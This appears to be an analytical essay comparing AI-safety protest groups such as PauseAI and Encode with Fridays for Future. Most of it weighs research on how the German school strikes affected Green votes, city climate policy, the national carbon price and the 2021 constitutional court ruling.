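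That worry made more sense when AI protest was new. By autumn 2026 the heads of AI companies were discussing catastrophe themselves, and a lawful march of a few hundred people could hardly set the tone, though violence still could. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The 20-year-old police arrested had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous couple of years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but it still had to answer for a man it didn't control. Even without violence, one commenter told da Rui and Fournes, the public will credit or blame PauseAI for whatever PauseAI US does, however often the two groups explain that they are separate. FFF faced a similar problem with Last Generation's road blockades.

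An unpopular protest can still help its cause. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain. The group blocked major roads, which most people resented, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers also warns that violence can bring down a whole movement. The critics' fear is justified for arson, but much less so for peaceful protests by pupils.

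### Allies

A large protest needs people who don't already fear extinction. In May 2024, *Why hasn't there been any significant AI protest* (sammyboiz, 2024) appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much AI safety work grew. A user called titotal replied that effective altruists protesting alone would draw tiny crowds, and that they would have to form coalitions, including with the AI ethicists some of them were used to mocking.

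Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would. A 2025 poll by Seismic supports him, as existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This is compatible with the later poll in which most Americans saw some risk to humanity's survival, because people can see that risk and still worry more about their jobs.

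The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such allies would push extinction risk out of any law that passes, and would squander the credibility AI safety experts now have. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that the cause would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand it. He said the two sides can't agree on the facts about, for example, data centres' water use.

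Rogers thinks climate groups can quarrel over almost everything because they all want less warming. AI protest has no equivalent shared goal. PauseAI's supporters propose the pause as one, on the grounds that it would help everyone with a complaint against AI. But halting the largest new models would not help an illustrator whose work was used to train existing ones, and a ban on image generators does nothing about extinction. The pause would do more for an office worker whom next year's model might replace, so labour is probably a better ally than the arts. Experts also take the worry about jobs seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, inequality and unemployment is one of only five risks that experts thought more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic even after sensible precautions.

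PauseAI tries to recruit widely and keep its message narrow. Its current campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. Chapters may add to PauseAI's mission statement and public positions but not contradict them. Local groups pass media requests to their national chapter, which passes the important ones to the global communications director. The central organisation can revoke a chapter's brand licence, and it plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use so that it could take those back too. FFF had no such controls when its members fell out over Gaza.

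It is doubtful so far that this works. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that "about half" of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other harms. The chapter deals with this by steering every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. A supporter who attended the London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that at the citizens' assembly after the march, people worried about present harms came to support a pause of their own accord. The same supporter disputed this, saying that each table listed its concerns and nobody changed their mind.

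A chapter that starts campaigning about water can be expelled under the rules, but the rules don't stop a speaker from saying what the crowd wants to hear. What Leicht fears already seems to be happening. But if the Australian estimate holds elsewhere, PauseAI, which is already small, would lose half its recruits by turning such people away.

### The "Greta Thunberg of AI"

Politico called Sneha Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI". She founded the youth group Encode Justice, now Encode, in California in 2020, when she was 15, the same age Thunberg was when she began striking. Revanur told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that her friends knew her as someone who did "this AI thing" and sometimes skipped class to go to Washington. But she went there to lobby, and Encode is known for its work on legislation, not for strikes.

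Encode began with 20 or 30 pupils who opposed Proposition 25, a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. They phoned voters and worked with community groups, and the measure lost by about 13 points. The bail industry also spent heavily against it, so the pupils can claim only part of the credit. Encode later grew to about 900 members in 30 countries. In 2022 its founder, Sneha Revanur, advised the White House on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has no legal force.

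Encode then co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill to make developers test their most powerful models and to hold them liable for catastrophes if they had neglected precautions. It passed with an average of two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after fierce opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI and technology investors. The Guardian's *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, an opinion piece by a supporter, cites a national poll in which 80% wanted him to sign. Groups sympathetic to the bill commissioned the polls, but 62% of Californians supported it even in a poll where an opponent helped to test the arguments against it. PauseAI would say that the bill had public support but lacked an organised constituency.

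Revanur doesn't want a pause. In an article urging Newsom to sign SB 1047, she and the actor Jason George wrote that AI's progress could not and should not be stopped. Encode could therefore ask for something a single governor could grant. Newsom granted a smaller request a year later, in September 2025, when he signed SB 53, which Encode had also co-sponsored. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not restrict what they build.

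## What the climate strikes changed in votes and policy

Encode co-sponsored specific bills, so its requests can be compared with what was enacted. FFF's influence is harder to trace because the strikers demanded results and left governments to choose the laws. Some advocates of AI-risk protest nonetheless credit climate activists, including FFF, with the strongest government action of recent years. That claim conflates an agenda effect (a change in what politicians and the media discuss) with a policy effect (a change in what governments enact). In Germany, where researchers have studied FFF most closely, the agenda effect was large. There was probably also a policy effect, but it was smaller and is much harder to isolate.

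### Attention and votes

Between 2000 and 2018, about 4% of Germans named environmental protection as one of the country's most pressing problems. During 2019 the share climbed from around 10% to almost 60%. The strikes spread over the same months, but Germans had also just lived through the drought and heat of 2018, so the timing alone doesn't establish how much the strikes contributed.

Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, examined whether the Greens gained more votes in German counties where more people had joined the strikes. Reliable crowd counts were scarce, and many strikers had travelled in from elsewhere, so the researchers estimated participation from mobile phone data. They listed 3,906 protests held in 2019 and obtained data on daily journeys within and between Germany's 401 counties.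 They used the days without strikes to estimate how many journeys to expect between any two counties. When more people than expected travelled to a county with a protest, they counted the extra journeys as participation by the county where the journeys began.

Some of those travellers must have been travelling for other reasons, such as shopping. But the estimates tracked the authorities' crowd figures where these existed, and the same method could predict how many football fans would leave a county for an away match.

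The researchers then calculated how much the Green vote in each county had changed since the previous election of the same kind, using European, federal and state elections from 2019 to 2021. The table shows what was associated with strike participation one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher.

| Outcome | Difference | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Green share of the vote | +0.76 percentage points | about 5% |
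| Intention to switch to the Greens, people living with children | +0.46 points | about 3% |
| The same, people without children | no clear difference | – |
| Climate share of tweets, all members of parliament | +0.41 points | 7% |
| Climate share of tweets, Green members | +1.05 points | 18% |
| Climate articles per local newspaper per day | +0.15 | 9% |

(The paper itself gives the Green gain as 0.5% of the party's vote, which looks like a slip, since 0.76 is about 5% of the party's earlier 15.4%.)

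The Greens gained almost six points on average in these elections, so a 0.76-point difference between counties is modest. But the method compares only counties in the same state at the same election. Thunberg's appearances on the evening news reached all of them, so the comparison misses any votes she won that way. The strikes may therefore have moved more votes nationally than the local figures indicate, though this method can't measure how many.

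The result for parents comes from a daily telephone poll of 76,563 people. Only respondents aged 31 to 55 who lived with children, the group most likely to have had a teenager at home, became more inclined to switch to the Greens as local strikes grew. The poll didn't record how old the children were or whether they had been on strike, so the idea that pupils persuaded their parents is an inference. The Green vote also rose in counties whose residents had travelled to strikes elsewhere, which supports the inference because neighbours would not have seen those strikes but families would have heard about them. There was about one extra Green vote for every 40 such travellers.

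Members of parliament tweeted more about the climate when strikes in their constituencies were large, but this was mainly true of the Greens and, to a lesser degree, the socialist Left party. Members of the CDU/CSU and the SPD, which were in government, showed no clear change. Most tweets about FFF from the far-right AfD were attacks. Newspapers published more about the climate where strikes were strong, although some of the extra articles were reports of the strikes themselves. These findings are evidence that the strikes moved the climate up the agenda, but the politicians who responded most already agreed with the strikers.

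### Whether the strikes won those votes

The researchers have described their result with varying confidence. The first version of the paper, *The Power of Youth* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2022), said that the local strength of the movement "led to more Green Party votes". Clean Energy Wire reported that Maria Waldinger, one of the researchers, spoke of a "positive causal link". The title of the version later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* uses the word "relationship", and this more cautious wording is right.

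The researchers found that counties with strong strikes in 2019 had not swung towards the Greens at earlier elections, even after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when environmental worries ran high. This makes it less likely that places already turning green produced both more strikers and more Green voters, or that these counties simply react more strongly whenever the environment is in the news.

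They also used rainfall to test whether the strikes affected votes. Rain kept some people at home on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, and it fell on counties regardless of their politics. If the Greens later did worse where it had rained unusually hard, the strikes were probably responsible for the difference. This test gives a gain of 0.43 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.85. A more common version of the calculation gives 2.3 points but can't rule out zero. The direct link between rain and the Green vote isn't statistically significant by the usual standard either, although they report it as significant. The rainfall results therefore favour a causal effect but don't establish one. Together with the evidence from the earlier elections, they make a local effect on votes likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

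The link was about as strong in the elections of 2020 and 2021, when Covid had pushed the climate down the agenda. Fabel and colleagues take this as a sign that the strikes had changed some people's attitudes as well as briefly drawing their attention to the climate.

### What 25 cities did

Policy effects are easiest to see in local government, where pupils could meet the people in charge. In *Assessing the impact of Fridays for Future on climate policy and policymaking*, Eckersley, Haupt and Kern (2025) studied 25 mid-sized German cities through council documents and 56 interviews with activists, officials and others. They concluded that all 25 changed how they made climate policy in response to Fridays for Future, and that 20 also changed the policy itself.

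The first of these findings is less impressive than it sounds, because in most cities the change amounted to consulting the activists, often at a meeting with the mayor. Three cities set up new bodies. Heidelberg, for instance, put FFF members on a working group that helped write its climate plan. Erlangen went furthest, with a citizens' assembly and a panel drawn from politics, business, science and local groups. Together they proposed 41 measures, and the council adopted and funded 14 of them.

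Policy changes ranged from climate emergency declarations to new spending. Of the 25 cities, 14 adopted tougher emissions targets, declared an emergency or made similar adjustments, and 16 introduced new plans or measures. Bonn listed 150 projects, including the renovation of public buildings. Seven cities began checking how council decisions would affect the climate. None of the cities put the climate ahead of economic growth.

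FFF achieved most in prosperous, fairly young cities that had done little about the climate before 2019, such as Erlangen and Würzburg. Cities like Freiburg, which already had ambitious policies, had less room to improve. In Cottbus and Brandenburg an der Havel, which are poorer and have older populations and a stronger far right, the councils didn't debate declaring a climate emergency. Ingolstadt, which depends on the carmaker Audi, changed little despite being rich, young and behind on climate policy.

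Eckersley and colleagues consider whether the cities would have acted anyway. They argue that because every city opened up its decisions to activists, which FFF had specifically demanded, FFF probably changed the policies too. That doesn't follow, because meeting activists is much easier than adopting a new target, which may cost the city a great deal of money. The study also had no cities without strikes for comparison, and activists naturally like to believe that they made the difference.

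Individual cases are more persuasive. In Münster, FFF petitioned the council to declare a climate emergency, and it did. The activists then campaigned with other groups for a carbon-neutral city by 2030 and won over Green councillors who had been sceptical. The mayor accepted the target against his will and now reports on progress every year. He probably would not have done so without the campaign.

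### The parties and the carbon price

National politicians' views also shifted. In a survey after the 2017 election, candidates of the CDU, CSU and the market-liberal FDP thought on average that existing climate policy was enough. By 2021 they had moved towards supporting more action, close to the SPD's position, while the AfD's candidates had moved the other way. Only a minority of candidates answered, and supporting more climate action in general does not commit a candidate to any particular law.

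It is easy to credit the strikes with too much. Germany, for example, decided to phase out coal power before they began. Its governing parties agreed to the phase-out in March 2018, and the commission that would choose the date began work that June, two months before Thunberg sat down outside the Riksdag. In January 2019 the commission recommended 2038 at the latest, and parliament wrote that into law the following year over FFF's objections. The strikes may have affected the details.

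The carbon price is a better candidate. The environment minister, Svenja Schulze, had wanted one since 2018, but the economy ministry still ruled it out in February 2019. Germany's target of cutting emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 dated from a 2016 plan, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The coalition had also promised a climate law before the strikes began. So the strikers didn't create the target or the plan to legislate, but in 2019 the government began to act more urgently and agreed to put a price on emissions.

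In May the Greens came second in the European election with about a fifth of the vote, and Merkel's coalition lost heavily. Three days later she promised a climate strategy by September. The Local's *Merkel 'climate cabinet' pledges to act fast* (2019) attributed the result partly to young voters energised by the school strikes, though it also mentioned anti-coal protests and a campaign by YouTube stars. This is the clearest case of votes creating pressure for policy, and Fabel and colleagues' results make it likely that the strikes won the Greens some of those votes.

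In July Merkel backed a carbon price. Clean Energy Wire's *Merkel backs national CO2 price, cites Greta-effect on policy* reports that she said of the strikers, "they've accelerated our actions", but added that the strange weather of 2018 had woken many people up. The German government's official summary of the same press conference, *We still have a lot of work ahead of us*, leaves out the strikes and gives the practical case that Germany was going to miss its 2020 target and that a carbon price was the most efficient way to meet the next one. Merkel had reasons to flatter popular young protesters, but a ministry that rejected the price in February already knew about the missed target and the hot summer. The strikes and the election are the best explanations for what had changed by July.

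The German government announced its climate package on 20 September, as 1.4 million people marched. It included a price of €10 a tonne on carbon dioxide from transport and heating fuels, starting in 2021 and rising to €35 by 2025. Sellers of petrol, diesel, heating oil and gas would have to buy certificates for the emissions, as the government's *Foundations in place for CO2 pricing* explains. Ministers would have to check every year whether the country was on course and make corrections if it wasn't. The coalition had negotiated the package overnight, so the size of that day's crowd could not have affected it, but all the negotiators had known for months that the strike was coming.

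FFF called the package "disastrous". Merkel defended it by saying that politicians, unlike scientists or impatient young protesters, can do only what they can get agreed, according to *Germany bets on slow-starting CO2 price, slew of incentives* (Egenter and Wettengel, 2019). Environmental groups, economists and climate scientists also thought the package too weak, as Das Parlament's *Klimaschutz wird Gesetz* reported. A month later, Schulze defended it in the Bundestag as the biggest climate package Germany had ever seen and described the protesters' wish to close every coal plant at once as radical (*Rede der Bundesministerin für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit, Svenja Schulze*, 2019).

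The Greens got the CO₂ price raised before it took effect. The government needed the state governments to agree to other parts of the package, and the Greens, who sat in many of them, used the negotiations to raise the starting price to €25 and the 2025 price to €55. A poll had found 59% of respondents opposed to an increase, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German lawmakers agree to raise planned CO₂ price for buildings, transport*. Much of the Greens' bargaining power came from state elections held before FFF existed. The strikes had made climate policy harder to block without persuading most Germans to pay more for petrol.

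Germany would probably have passed some kind of climate law in 2019 or 2020 without the school strikes. It is much less clear that the law would have come with a carbon price, and the price is the best evidence that FFF influenced a national government's policy.

### The court ruling and what followed

In April 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that part of the new climate law was unconstitutional. Luisa Neubauer of FFF, one of the complainants, called the ruling a huge success for young people who had been on strike for over two years (Germanwatch, *Historic win for climate constitutional complaint*, 2021). But environmental organisations backed all four complaints, and the file number of the first shows that it reached the court in 2018, when the German strikes were still tiny.

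Protest played little part in the judges' reasoning. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), they started from the state's constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life. Parliament had tied that duty to the Paris temperature limits, and the UN's climate panel had estimated how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit within them. Germany's law would let the country use up most of its share by 2030, so later generations would face drastic cuts and lose much of their freedom. The court left the 55% target in place but ordered parliament to set out, by the end of 2022, how emissions would fall after 2030.

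The strikes plausibly helped indirectly. They had sped up the law that the complainants then challenged, and its yearly emission limits gave the judges specific figures to compare with the Paris goals. The main credit belongs to the lawyers and to the scientists whose estimates they used.

The government responded within two weeks, and in June parliament raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65% and brought carbon neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The court had not required a tougher target for 2030. But the European Union had just tightened its own, which would have forced Germany to do more anyway, and a federal election was three months away, with the Greens strong in the polls. The strikes probably deserve a small share of the credit here too, because they had helped make the Greens a threat. The floods that killed more than 180 people in Germany that July played no part, because parliament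 had voted three weeks earlier.

Later governments kept the targets but weakened their enforcement. In 2019 Schulze had called the duty to correct course every year "immensely important". A reform in 2024, passed by a coalition that included the Greens, ended the binding yearly limits for individual sectors such as transport. The government now has to act only if forecasts show, two years running, that the country as a whole will emit too much by 2030. The government also froze the carbon price for a year during the energy crisis.

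### Beyond Germany, and after 2021

Germany suited Fridays for Future unusually well because it has proportional voting and an established Green party that worried parents could vote for. Fabel and colleagues warn that the same strikes might have achieved less elsewhere.

In Sweden, where the strikes began, the Greens' share fell from about 15% to under 12% at the May 2019 European election, while the German Greens made large gains. Australia's conservative government, which had told pupils to be less activist, was re-elected that month. In Switzerland the Greens made record gains in October 2019, but in June 2021 voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the cost of petrol and flights. These results had many causes and don't isolate the effect of the strikes. The Swedish Greens, for example, might have done even worse without Thunberg. Christopher Barrie, Thomas Fleming and Sam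 Rowan (2023) studied the strikes' effect in Britain. They found that local strikes led members of parliament to say more about the climate on Twitter but not in Parliament, which is a very weak effect on the political agenda.

The strikes' effect on emissions is unknown. Neither of the two main German studies measures emissions, and unrelated events can easily hide a small change. For example, Germany narrowly met the 2020 target that Merkel had given up on, partly because the pandemic kept people at home.

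The strikes have since lost much of the attention and votes they gained. The German Greens' share in European elections roughly doubled to 20.5% in 2019, then fell to 11.9% in 2024. Before the 2025 federal election, Friedrich Merz, who later became chancellor, insisted that the economy came before climate policy, the Green European Journal reported. In October 2025, 57% of Germans in a YouGov poll did not support frequent FFF protests, up from 49% a year earlier, according to DPA's *Survey* (2025). The carbon price has lasted better, reaching €55 a tonne in 2025, the level the Greens had negotiated in December 2019.
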